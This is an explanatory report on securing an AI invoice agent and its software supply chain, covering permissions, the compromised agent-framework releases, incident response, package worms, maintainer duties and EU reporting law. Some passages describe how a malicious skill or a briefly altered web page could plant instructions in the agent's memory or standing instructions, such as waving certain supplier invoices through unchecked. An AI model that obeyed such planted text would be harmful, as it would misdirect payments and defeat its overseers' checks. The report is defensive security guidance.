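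Reading every combination of skills soon becomes impractical, since twelve skills make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. It is easier to check what the agent can do with all its skills loaded. If it can both read confidential records and send something outside the company, the department should remove one of those abilities or split the skills between two agents that don't share a folder.

An approver may also need to see the agent's earlier actions to notice the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares ordinary approval prompts with a screen that links each request to what the agent has already done and shows the combined consequence. In the example, when the agent requests to publish a file, the screen would show that the file contains supplier prices.

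### The invoice agent before and after

These are the permissions the colleague finds in December, and the ones she would leave in place:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The whole shared mailbox | One folder of copied invoices |
| Sending mail | Any address | Colleagues only, enforced by the mail system |
| Opening PDFs | Inside the agent, next to all its passwords | In a separate program with no passwords or network |
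| Accounting system | Can mark invoices as paid | Can list open invoices and propose matches |
| Payments | Drafts the payee, account and amount | Proposes invoice numbers only |
| Approval | A manager approves the agent's own list | A second person releases the batch on the bank's website |
| Outgoing connections | Anywhere | Four named services |
| Credentials | Stored passwords in one service account | One-hour tokens where possible, with a separate account for each task |
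| Updates and tests | On the production server | On a test machine without production secrets |

The accounting system has to enforce the change in the fourth row. The MCP server still offers the operation that marks an invoice as paid, and the skill can still include an instruction not to use it, but the request now fails because the agent's login doesn't have permission.

With the new permissions, malware in the PDF package could do little more than give the agent false invoice data. Malware in the gateway library, which runs in the second program, could still read the invoice fields and the list of open invoices. It could perhaps send them out through the language model provider, if the attacker also has an account there. It could no longer change a supplier's bank details or pay anyone.

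### What the limits cost

The colleague expects to need about nine working days, mostly to split the agent and set up the accounts. The PDF program is the awkward part, because the agent could previously open a file itself and now has to pass it to another program and wait for the result. Somebody also has to maintain the rules. If the exchange-rate provider moves to a new address, which may happen on the last day of the quarter, the agent will stop working until a person updates the list.

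The department also loses some of the convenience that made the agent popular. In June the analyst asked for the agent to be allowed to mark invoices as paid because doing it by hand was tedious, and now her colleagues have to do it themselves again. If the company pays 400 invoices a month and checking each match takes 20 seconds, the work takes about two and a quarter hours a month.

A person could end up doing those 400 checks as automatically as people approved the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The accounting system can reduce the number of checks by applying its own fixed rule. It accepts a match if the supplier, invoice number and amount all agree with its records, and a person checks only the rest. If 5% of invoices don't agree, the person has 20 to check each month and can spend several minutes on each.

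The effect of interruptions is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes, which suggests that frequent prompts slow teams down considerably. But the teams that adopted it early may have been faster anyway, and completing more code changes doesn't necessarily mean doing more useful work.

Not every side project needs nine days of work. In January, when the agent ran on the analyst's laptop and printed a list, a read-only login was enough. The other limits would have been easiest to add in June, when she asked the administrator for permission to change the ledger and there was only that one permission to consider. If the department can make only one of the changes now, it should start with the payment process, because that needs almost no programming and protects against the largest loss.

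## Responding when a component turns out to be compromised

Even with tighter permissions, the department needs a plan for when it learns that a component is malicious. By then the malware has usually finished stealing passwords and keys, so disabling them quickly matters most.

The colleague from IT bases a drill on a real attack. In November 2026 someone published malicious releases of agent-framework, the Python package for Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The invoice agent has never used the package, but she imagines that it did, with the loose requirement `agent-framework>=1.26`, and that the server rebuilt the agent at 20:50 UTC on 17 November, three weeks before the department had an inventory or any of the new limits.

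### Two malicious releases of agent-framework

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, gives the upload times. KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026) adds StepSecurity's record of when PyPI quarantined each release.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes version 1.26.0, which is clean |
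| 17 November, 20:35 | An attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.2 |
| 25 November | Microsoft publishes a statement and keeps the project's repository closed |

Both releases, like one of litellm's March releases, contained a `.pth` file that ran the malware whenever Python started. The malware collected environment variables whose names included words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD, read dozens of credential files and took secrets from up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new login tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Applications kept working because the malicious releases still loaded the genuine core of the framework, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

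Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got in. Read found no 1.26.1 tag in the repository, and the release was a single wheel, whereas Microsoft normally publishes two files and a matching core package. This suggests a direct upload. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) also points to a maintainer account created the same day. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) describes how an attacker used a stolen PyPI token six months earlier to publish malicious versions of another Microsoft package, but Wiz has not linked the two attacks.

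After PyPI blocked the first release, the attacker could still publish and took two minutes to put out a second. The second release used different file names, so anyone who searched only for the files from 1.26.1 would have missed it.

### Why removing the package is not enough

Running `pip uninstall agent-framework` starts Python, because pip is a Python program, and Python runs the malware once more before pip deletes it. KBY Technologies attributes this warning to the security company JFrog. Running `pip list` to check for the package would also run the malware.

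Uninstalling also can't recover what the malware has already sent. A copied password works from the attacker's own computer until somebody revokes it.

Some malicious packages install a second program that remains after the package is removed. GitGuardian (2026) describes a July attack on AsyncAPI, a set of JavaScript tools, in which the malicious packages set up a background service on the victim's machine. IronWorm, which JFrog found in 36 npm packages in June, used a rootkit, a program that conceals malware from the rest of the system, so even a careful search of an infected machine could miss it.

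### The order of the response

1. **Find every machine that installed the bad version.** Until the team knows this, it can't tell which machines to isolate or which credentials to replace.
2. **Isolate those machines.** They should lose their network connection but stay switched on, because their memory may hold evidence. If they stay connected, the malware can steal the replacement passwords too.
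3. **Replace every credential they could reach**, working from a clean machine. The attacker can use these credentials from anywhere, so this shouldn't wait for a full investigation.
4. **Look for persistence**, meaning anything the attacker left behind to keep access. This has to happen before the rebuild, which destroys evidence. It covers online accounts as well as the machines.
5. **Rebuild the machines** from sources older than the attack.
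6. **Tell those affected.** A full account has to wait until the team knows what it lost, but a short warning should go out much earlier if other people could lose money in the meantime. (Legal deadlines may also require this, as the next section explains.)

Wiz's advice for another attack, reprinted in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), lists rebuilding before replacing credentials. Wiz may not have meant the steps to be followed in that order, but a company that did so would leave the stolen credentials working until the rebuild was finished.

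The damage may also come later, from someone other than the original attacker. *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on these attacks (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), reports that the group known as TeamPCP sold stolen credentials or shared them with ransomware and extortion groups. A week without further incidents after a theft is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has passed.

### What the department would have had to check

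The colleague can look for the folder that pip creates for each installed version, using a command that doesn't start Python:

```text
find / -name 'agent_framework-1.26.[12].dist-info' 2>/dev/null
```

This finds either release, whatever the malware's files are named. She would run it on the server and the analyst's laptop, and check any container images from that evening.

An empty result doesn't rule out a compromise, because the server's packages may have been replaced since. She would then need the installation log from 17 November, or a firewall log showing a connection to webhook.site, the public service that received the stolen data. The department had neither in November. The new rule, which allows connections to only four services, would have blocked the upload.

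Isolating the server would have caused little disruption in November, when the department also matched invoices by hand. Since 7 December the department has relied on the agent alone, so the plan has to include who will do the matching and where the old spreadsheet is.

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* advises replacing every secret on any machine that installed either version. For the invoice agent's server, the list might look like this:

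| Credential | Replacement | What to check since 20:50 on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Set a new password and end all open sessions | Unfamiliar logins, new forwarding rules |
| Accounting system | Create a new login and disable the old one | Changed bank details, invoices marked as paid |
| Language model | Create a new key and revoke the old one | Unusual use or cost |
| The server's Azure identity, if it has one | Remove its permissions until any copied tokens expire | New users, keys or machines |

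The list could be longer if the agent ran as an administrator. Linux normally lets a program read the environment variables only of programs running under the same account, but with administrator rights the malware could have read those of every program on the server.

The step in the Azure row may be unnecessary. KBY Technologies reports that StepSecurity could not confirm that the malware obtained any tokens, and that JFrog found one of the malware's requests was malformed. The colleague would still take that step, since it takes a few minutes.

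After creating a new key, she also has to revoke the old one. The October attack on litellm began with a key that the company had taken offline but never revoked. So she tries to log in with the old credential for each entry, and ticks the entry off only when the login fails.

She would clear pip's download cache and any internal mirror, either of which may still hold the malicious files, and rebuild the server from a lockfile created before 17 November. A lockfile created that evening would be no use. GitGuardian gives the same warning about lockfiles created during the AsyncAPI attack.

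Anyone who could read the shared mailbox knows the suppliers' bank details and what they are owed, which is enough to write a convincing fake invoice. The department would warn the suppliers and the bank on the first day.

### Worms that publish with stolen credentials

A worm is malware that spreads by itself, and in a package registry it needs only a stolen credential to do so. It runs on a developer's machine or a build server and looks for npm and GitHub tokens. If a token can change or publish other packages, the worm adds itself to them and releases new versions. When people install those versions, the worm searches their machines for more tokens.

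The first well-known worm of this kind, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm in September 2025, and a new version followed in November. In May 2026, people claiming a connection to TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

A variant called Miasma infected Red Hat's packages in June, then smaller ones. Its PyPI counterpart, Hades, used a `.pth` file and reached at least 29 packages, including MCP libraries. GitGuardian cites a combined total of more than 100 packages.

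ChainDrop followed on 4 August. An attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, added malicious files to the main branch and immediately made a release. The project's own build system published the release, so it had valid provenance. The August attack on openapi-react-query-codegen came from the same family, and its releases also had valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

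A person is unlikely to revoke a stolen token before an automated worm first uses it, but revoking it even an hour later prevents every release the worm would have made with it after that. A company that publishes packages also needs to check them for releases it didn't make, because its customers may be the next victims. ChainDrop sent its stolen data to a public GitHub repository with the description "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again", so finding such a repository in a company's account would be a strong sign of infection.

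The finance department publishes nothing, so the worm would probably stop there. It would still have taken the passwords.

### How many packages ChainDrop infected

The published counts for ChainDrop look contradictory:

- Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026) names keyv and eight related packages.
- Muncaster gives more than 430 packages.
- TechRadar has more than 1,300 packages in its headline, but quotes Aikido's count of at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions.

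The figure of 1,300 is therefore a count of versions, about 1.6 for each infected package. The figure of 430 was probably correct earlier, since the count was still rising when both articles appeared on 5 August. Some of the rise must have come from the worm spreading, and some may have come from researchers finding packages it had already infected. The best figure is at least 868 infected packages.

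The number of versions matters more to the department, because a server installs a particular version and an infected package usually has many clean versions.

The infected packages also have a combined two billion downloads a month, according to the reports. Four of them (keyv, cacheable, flat-cache and file-entry-cache) account for about 1.7 billion, and the other 860 or so make up the rest. As with chalk and debug, the total includes downloads of clean versions.

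### MALFEX and the gaps in advisories

ChainDrop became news within a day, but a campaign called MALFEX went unreported for far longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October 2026 on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A machine that installed the earliest one could have been infected for more than three years before anyone reported the campaign.

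Many scanners detect compromised packages by comparing installed packages with a database of advisories, which are public notices naming the bad versions. If nobody has written an advisory for a package, the scanner reports nothing, just as it would for a safe package. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) found that advisories did not cover some of the MALFEX threats.

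The colleague also keeps every dated inventory and lockfile so that she can check old installations against new reports. If the analyst had tried one of the MALFEX packages in 2024 and removed it a month later, the December inventory would not list it, but a password it stole might still work.

### Who finds malicious releases

Discovery can take minutes or years:

| Malicious packages | Time until detection or removal |
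|---|---|
| Fake payment packages on npm and PyPI, July 2026 | About 6 minutes until detection |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes until quarantine |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | About 4 hours until removal |
| MALFEX | More than 3 years for the earliest package |

Popularity explains only part of this. More people look at a package with millions of users, but the fake payment packages were new and obscure, and Socket, a company that automatically scans new uploads, caught them almost at once. Scanners of this kind check what a package does, so they don't need an advisory. They can still miss malware that behaves in a way they weren't designed to detect.

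Sometimes a user notices the compromise first, like the engineer whose computer froze during the March attack on litellm. An outside researcher was the first to notice the TanStack attack. Registries usually act on such reports, and even PyPI's automatic quarantine depends on trusted reporters.

The publisher of a compromised component may be the slowest source of information about it. Wiz had published an analysis of the agent-framework releases by about 22:00 UTC on the evening of the attack. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) followed an hour later. By 22 November, the only statement KBY Technologies could find from Microsoft was a brief comment to the press that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content.

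Taylor (2026) gave the fuller statement on 25 November in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, calling the closure of the repository a necessary precaution. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has confirmed both releases were unauthorised and advises affected companies to rebuild their environments and renew their credentials. A department that waited for that advice would have left its stolen passwords working for eight days.

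Someone at the company should subscribe to alerts from a few security researchers and have the authority to isolate a machine in response to an alert. Early reports will occasionally be wrong, but a false alarm would only mean perhaps a day of matching by hand for the finance department.

But nobody there reads alerts at ten in the evening. If the colleague had seen the report at nine the next morning, the attacker would already have had the passwords for twelve hours. For a small department, the cooldown and the firewall rule are more useful than a fast response.

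### Confirmed victims

The number of organisations that lost credentials through agent-framework is unknown. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week. At that rate, it would have had only about 160 downloads, across all versions, in the 39 minutes when a malicious version was available.

Better evidence comes from the free webhook.site address that the attacker used. Read confirmed that it captured at most 50 requests, so there were at most 50 successful thefts. There could be fewer victims, because one infected machine could send its data several times. No company seems to have said publicly that it was a victim.

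This silence is common. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google supported customers affected by the axios attack in at least 15 industries and 13 countries, but they don't name the customers. "Affected" could include a company that installed the compromised release and lost nothing.

OpenAI, which had to replace its signing certificates after the axios attack, is one of the few companies named as affected by a compromised component. LiteLLM is another, because the attack on Trivy reached it before reaching its users. LiteLLM has published accounts of what happened, but staying silent would have been hard when its own package was spreading malware. A company that only used a compromised package has no such pressure to disclose it, and may not even know.

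### Finding copies of a malicious skill

Names and version numbers don't help much in finding a skill, so the colleague would start with the hashes in her inventory. But a hash matches only exact copies, so it would miss any copy in which somebody may have changed a word or translated the text.

It is better to search for something the attack can't work without, such as the address it contacts:

```text
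grep -rIl 'bad-address.example' /home /srv
```

This lists every text file in those folders that contains the address. She would run it on each computer that has an agent. She would also search the company's code repositories, including old branches, because a colleague could later copy the skill from there.

### Agent settings and memory

Deleting a malicious skill may leave its effects in place. Many agents start every session by reading a file of standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, and some also save notes for later. While the skill was active, it could have told the agent to add a line to either, for instance that invoices from a certain supplier need no further checks. The agent would keep following that line after the skill was gone.

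The colleague would check these places:

- standing instructions and saved notes
- the list of commands that the agent may run without asking
- connected MCP servers
- commands that run automatically when a session starts or on a schedule
- other skills, which the agent may have edited

The best way to find what a compromised skill changed in an agent's memory and settings is to compare each file with a copy from before the skill was installed, which is a good reason to keep agent settings in a repository. Without such a copy, the user can look for files that changed after the installation date, but malware can alter the dates. For an invoice agent, it is simpler to delete the memory and rewrite the settings. A developer whose agent has a year of useful notes would probably rather read through them. A person should do the checking, because the agent would have to load the suspect instructions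 to examine them.

The credentials to replace include the agent's own logins. GitGuardian reports that in a July attack on Jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript code, the malware searched for the stored credentials of AI assistants, including Claude Desktop and Cursor.

The hardest case would have been the exchange-rate page that the analyst's first skill linked to. If its owner had added an instruction for one afternoon and then removed it, every file on the server would still have the right hash. Only a log of what the agent read and did that day could reveal the instruction. Without one, somebody would have to compare each payment since January with the supplier's records.

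## What maintainers, users and registries each owe

Suppose a malicious release of the PDF package had stolen the suppliers' bank details. A supplier could blame the volunteer who maintains the package, the registry that delivered it, or the company that installed it without reading the code. The volunteer would probably owe the supplier nothing, partly because of the package's licence.

### Code supplied "as is"

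An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. Nearly all such licences also supply the code "as is", which means the author doesn't promise that it works and accepts no liability for damage. The MIT, Apache and GPL licences all have clauses with much the same effect, but the wording varies. Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, quotes the MIT version and overstates the similarity by claiming that every open-source licence contains the same paragraph.

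In many countries the clause can't exclude an author's liability for deliberate harm. It also doesn't affect what the company owes the suppliers, because they never accepted the licence. If malware sent a payment to a thief's account, the company would normally still owe the supplier the money.

The skill the analyst copied may have had no licence. Most public skills have no licence field, although some may have a licence elsewhere in their repositories. An author who publishes without a licence hasn't disclaimed anything, but hasn't given anyone permission to copy the work either.

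### Whether a volunteer is a supplier

Depierre, who maintains open-source libraries, objects to the phrase "software supply chain". A car maker can set conditions for the firm that makes its cables because it pays that firm. The companies that use his libraries don't pay him, so he sees no reason to accept their rules on testing, releases and account security. He would gladly become a supplier for a fair price, under a different licence.

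This is a good answer to a company that demands free work. But Depierre also writes that he owes users nothing, which goes too far if it means he doesn't owe them honesty.

Maintainers do not owe users further work, but they do owe them honesty about what a release contains. In January 2022, Marak Squires sabotaged two of his own npm packages. He added an endless loop to colors, which colours terminal text and had more than 20 million downloads a week, so that programs using it printed garbled text without stopping. He also emptied faker, which generates test data. Squires had complained in 2020 that large companies were using his work for free. He was entitled to stop working or to charge for future versions. Instead, he published the sabotage as ordinary releases, and people installed them because they trusted his earlier ones.

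### Basic care when a project changes hands

Some people argue that publishing code to millions of users creates a duty of basic care. The event-stream attack is a good test of this view.

By 2018 Dominic Tarr no longer used event-stream, an npm package he maintained for handling streams of data, though it was downloaded roughly two million times a week. A stranger called right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the right to publish. In September the new maintainer added a dependency, flatmap-stream. In October a malicious version of flatmap-stream was released, with hidden code that stole keys from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. No user raised the alarm until late November.

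Tarr earned nothing from event-stream and hadn't chosen to have so many users. If a maintainer's duties grew with the number of downloads, the people who gave away the most useful code would owe the most further work. Handing a project to a willing newcomer is also often responsible, since an abandoned package gets no fixes.

Still, Tarr could have announced the change, or marked the package as unmaintained and asked the newcomer to publish under a new name. Users would then have had to decide whether to trust a stranger. Turning on two-factor authentication and setting up trusted publishing are similarly small jobs. It seems fair to expect any maintainer to do jobs that take about an hour, however many users the package has. But companies that want several hours of work every week should expect to pay for it.

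A registry can also make basic security measures mandatory. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, so its users no longer depend on each maintainer choosing to turn it on.

### XZ Utils: an attacker who did two years of useful work

In his spare time, Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. He replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health had limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and eventually published releases.

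In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a back door that could let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March because logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems.

Collin wasn't careless, since he had seen two years of good work from Jia Tan before the attack, far more than Tarr had seen from right9ctrl. A volunteer can't investigate who is behind an account, and few would refuse help from someone so reliable. Basic care by maintainers is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have stopped this attacker, so users need other protection.

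### Equifax: a fix that the user did not apply

The organisation that profits from a component is the most obvious one to check it, and only it can do some of the work. On 7 March 2017, the volunteers behind Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. Two days later, the credit bureau Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours. The instruction didn't reach the right person, and a scan failed to find the vulnerable system.

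Attackers got in on 13 May, 67 days after the fix came out, and stole data on about 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with US authorities. The maintainers had done their part by releasing the fix, but they couldn't install it on Equifax's computers and didn't know that Equifax used their code.

Similarly, only the finance department knows that the PDF package runs near its payment systems, and only the department can limit what the package can access. That is a strong reason to give users most of the responsibility. The case for making every user read every package is weaker, because thousands of companies would repeat the same review, and most would do it badly.

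### What registries can take on

A registry receives every upload and can block a bad release for everyone at once, so it could check each release once on behalf of thousands of companies.

Volume makes manual review difficult. PyPI gets about 700 to 800 new projects a day. If a person spent forty minutes on each, roughly the time researchers needed to label one skill by hand, 750 projects would take 500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 60 people, every day. The estimate excludes new releases of existing projects, such as the malicious versions of litellm.

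PyPI relies heavily on automated scans by outside researchers and on reports from users, 13 of whom reported the litellm releases in March. Two security specialists work on PyPI and the wider Python ecosystem. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, supports both positions.

Review before publication has worked on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues describe how OpenAI required both automated and human checks for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a language model. OpenAI closed the plugin system in April 2024 because few people had adopted it, not because the reviews had failed. A marketplace with a million skills can't review every upload this way, but it could perhaps review the few hundred skills that it features or ranks highest.

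Safer defaults are an efficient way for registries to protect users. When npm stopped running install scripts automatically, it protected everyone who used the new version, including people who had never heard of the problem. It seems reasonable to expect registries to provide safe defaults, respond quickly to reports and warn users when a package changes hands, though they can't guarantee that every package is safe.

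### Maintainers' pay and workload

The figure people usually quote is that 60% of open-source maintainers work unpaid. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* takes it from a 2025 report on burnout by the psychologist Miranda Heath, but it appears to go back to a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers. The figure is therefore about two years old and may be a poor guide to current conditions.

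Heath reviewed academic research and 57 pieces of community material and interviewed seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Seven interviews can show how burnout happens but not how common it is. The software company Sentry funded the work through the Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers, so the funder had an interest in the result. On the Open Source Pledge site, Heath describes maintainers whose unpaid project becomes a second job after their working day.

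Money might not solve this. According to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers in one survey had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Their main reasons were competing priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Fewer cited insufficient pay (38%), though that was up from 32% in the previous survey. Depierre (2026), in *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well*, complains that people call for payment without asking whether it would help maintainers. Someone with a full-time job and a family may not want a second employer. But money could let another maintainer give up other paid work or hire someone to share the work.

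AI has added to maintainers' work. Heath mentions proposed changes from people who used AI to write code they didn't understand. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, blamed the large number of worthless reports, many of them AI-written. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty security reports to curl described a real vulnerability.

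The reports then improved. By the spring, Stenberg was describing many credible reports of flaws found with AI. These reports are good for users, but a real flaw takes a volunteer longer to handle than a bogus report does, because someone has to fix it. A company that uses AI to find flaws in a volunteer's code could help by sending a tested fix with each report.

### Who pays for open-source security

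Firms that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, so a company with five developers would pay at least $10,000. Splitting that equally among the invoice agent's 61 packages would give each about $164, too little to pay for much of a maintainer's time. The company would do better to support the two or three small projects it would find hardest to replace.

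Registries and foundations rely on larger donors. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. The money would have paid for tools to check every upload to PyPI automatically. In January 2026, Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years, with a focus on security. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation for open-source security more broadly.

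AI companies have good reasons to fund registries, since their products install the packages they host and their models find many of the flaws in them. But a registry that depends on a few donors may have to cut security staff when one loses interest.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and volunteers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security requirements for digital products on the EU market. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions will apply from 11 December 2027.

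The Act covers software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Free software can still be covered, because a company may give it away to sell another service. But maintainers don't become commercial suppliers merely by accepting donations without seeking a profit, publishing regular releases, or taking code or money from companies. The Act also places no duties on people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

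The PDF package's maintainer is therefore almost certainly outside it. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the European Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms this general approach. The guidance is useful but not binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* acknowledges.

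Hosting a package doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially, so registries such as PyPI don't take on a distributor's duties for everything people upload.

The Act creates a category, the open-source steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A foundation behind a widely used library is a typical example. An individual can't be a steward. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and from December 2027 they must also report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. They can't be fined. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) warns that the originally published text appears to allow fines for late reports, which a July 2025 correction removed.

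It is less clear whether a company can be a steward if it also sells software, as the publisher of a gateway library might. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the English text defines a steward as someone "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that sells a product. The French text, which has equal legal force, excludes only the manufacturer of the software in question. The Commission's guidance is more generous than either version and allows one company to be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one, but a court could disagree.

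The Open Source Security Foundation has warned that 66% of open-source practitioners are unaware of the Cyber Resilience Act and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). Most volunteers may never need to comply, but they can expect questions from companies that must.

### What the Act requires of companies that supply software

Under the Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or has it developed and markets it under their own name, even for free. The analyst's company uses the invoice agent only internally, so it isn't a manufacturer. Fermigier's account of the Commission's advice suggests that a contractor who had written the agent and delivered it under their own name would be one.

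The company's position would change if it sold the agent to other finance departments, and would then depend on how they used the agent. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not a web application that they only access remotely.

If customers installed the agent themselves, the company would have to exercise due diligence over all 61 packages from December 2027, including those whose maintainers are outside the Act. The European Union suggests four kinds of check:

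- whether the component carries the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity
- whether it gets regular security updates
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- additional security tests

A company only has to check a package as thoroughly as the risk warrants. A volunteer's package will usually lack the CE mark, so the easiest checks are its update history and the vulnerability databases. XZ Utils would have passed both on the day Jia Tan released the back door. These checks are better for finding neglected software than for detecting an attack.

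The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the maintainer and to share any fix it has written. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product for a support period, normally at least five years. If the PDF package's maintainer quit in the second year, the company would have to repair the package itself or replace it.

Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On a plain reading, these fines start only in December 2027, but ComplexDiscovery found no official guidance on how authorities will enforce the reporting duties before then.

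By September 2026 the EU also hadn't published any of the technical standards that would give companies a clear way to comply. Nor had it set up the voluntary programme that would let a manufacturer, user or public body pay for a security assessment of a free package. One such assessment might spare thousands of companies from repeating the same work.

### Rules for banks and card payments

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. They must keep an inventory of their IT systems and a register of their contracts with IT suppliers. More detailed rules under DORA require them to track third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions. Where feasible, they must analyse and test open-source code before using it in production.

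A bank with the same invoice agent wouldn't list the PDF package in its register of contracts, because it would have no contract with the maintainer. This fits Depierre's view that a volunteer isn't a supplier. But if the agent supported a critical or important function, the bank would still have to track the package as a library. DORA doesn't apply to the analyst's department, because she works for an ordinary company, but it does apply to the bank that makes the payments.

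Card companies and banks enforce PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, through contracts rather than by law. Since 31 March 2025, requirement 6.3.2 has required organisations to keep an inventory of the software they write or commission and the third-party components in it. They must also install fixes for critical vulnerabilities within a month. Equifax had left a vulnerability unpatched for more than twice that long when attackers got in.

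The standard covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The department pays by bank transfer, so the standard probably doesn't apply to the agent. That could change if a supplier's invoices started to include card numbers, even if nobody changed the code.

### How quickly a company must report a theft

In the drill, the colleague from IT learned of the stolen passwords at 9 a.m. on 18 November. The deadlines would depend on what kind of company she worked for and what the thief took.

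| Situation | Law | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief obtained personal data, and people are at risk | GDPR, the EU's data protection law | To the privacy regulator within 72 hours | Further details as the company learns them |
| The company is a bank, and the incident is major | DORA | To the financial supervisor within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | An update within 72 hours of the first report, then a final report within a month of the update |
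| The company sells the agent, and the product carried the malware | Cyber Resilience Act | To the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours | A fuller report within 72 hours of learning of it, then a final report within a month |

Only the GDPR row matters to the department. A sole trader's bank details are personal data, so the department would have to report the theft by 9 a.m. on 21 November, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the department would also have to tell the people affected without undue delay. This is another reason to know in advance which invoices the agent can read.

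The company in the last row would have to report even if the malware came from someone else's package. The Act treats an incident as severe if it can lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026. A person has to type in each report because the platform doesn't yet accept automated submissions.

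A manufacturer has to report an ordinary vulnerability only if an attacker is already exploiting it. Fermigier adds that a vulnerability in a dependency has to be reported only if the product also contains the faulty code and can run it.

One incident can require reports under several laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025 to let companies report once through a single entry point. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the entry point would open 18 months after the Omnibus takes effect, or up to six months later if the system isn't working properly. Companies therefore probably won't be able to use it before the spring of 2028.

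### US federal policy

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. For several years, the federal government tried to improve software by requiring its suppliers to sign a standard form about how they developed it. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that requirement. Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for based on the risk, and may still request the form or an SBOM. CISA's guidance on SBOMs is voluntary for private companies.

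A US company can still face legal action for neglecting a known flaw. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned that it would use its consumer protection powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to address the Log4j flaw, and cited Equifax as an earlier example. So the pressure in the US also falls mostly on the company that uses the component, but usually after consumers have been harmed.

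In January 2025, the government also gave up one way of learning from such failures when it dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4j.

### A text file by an anonymous author

These laws and standards assume that someone can identify the software and, usually, the company behind it. But the skill the analyst copied in January was mostly a page of English by an unknown author.

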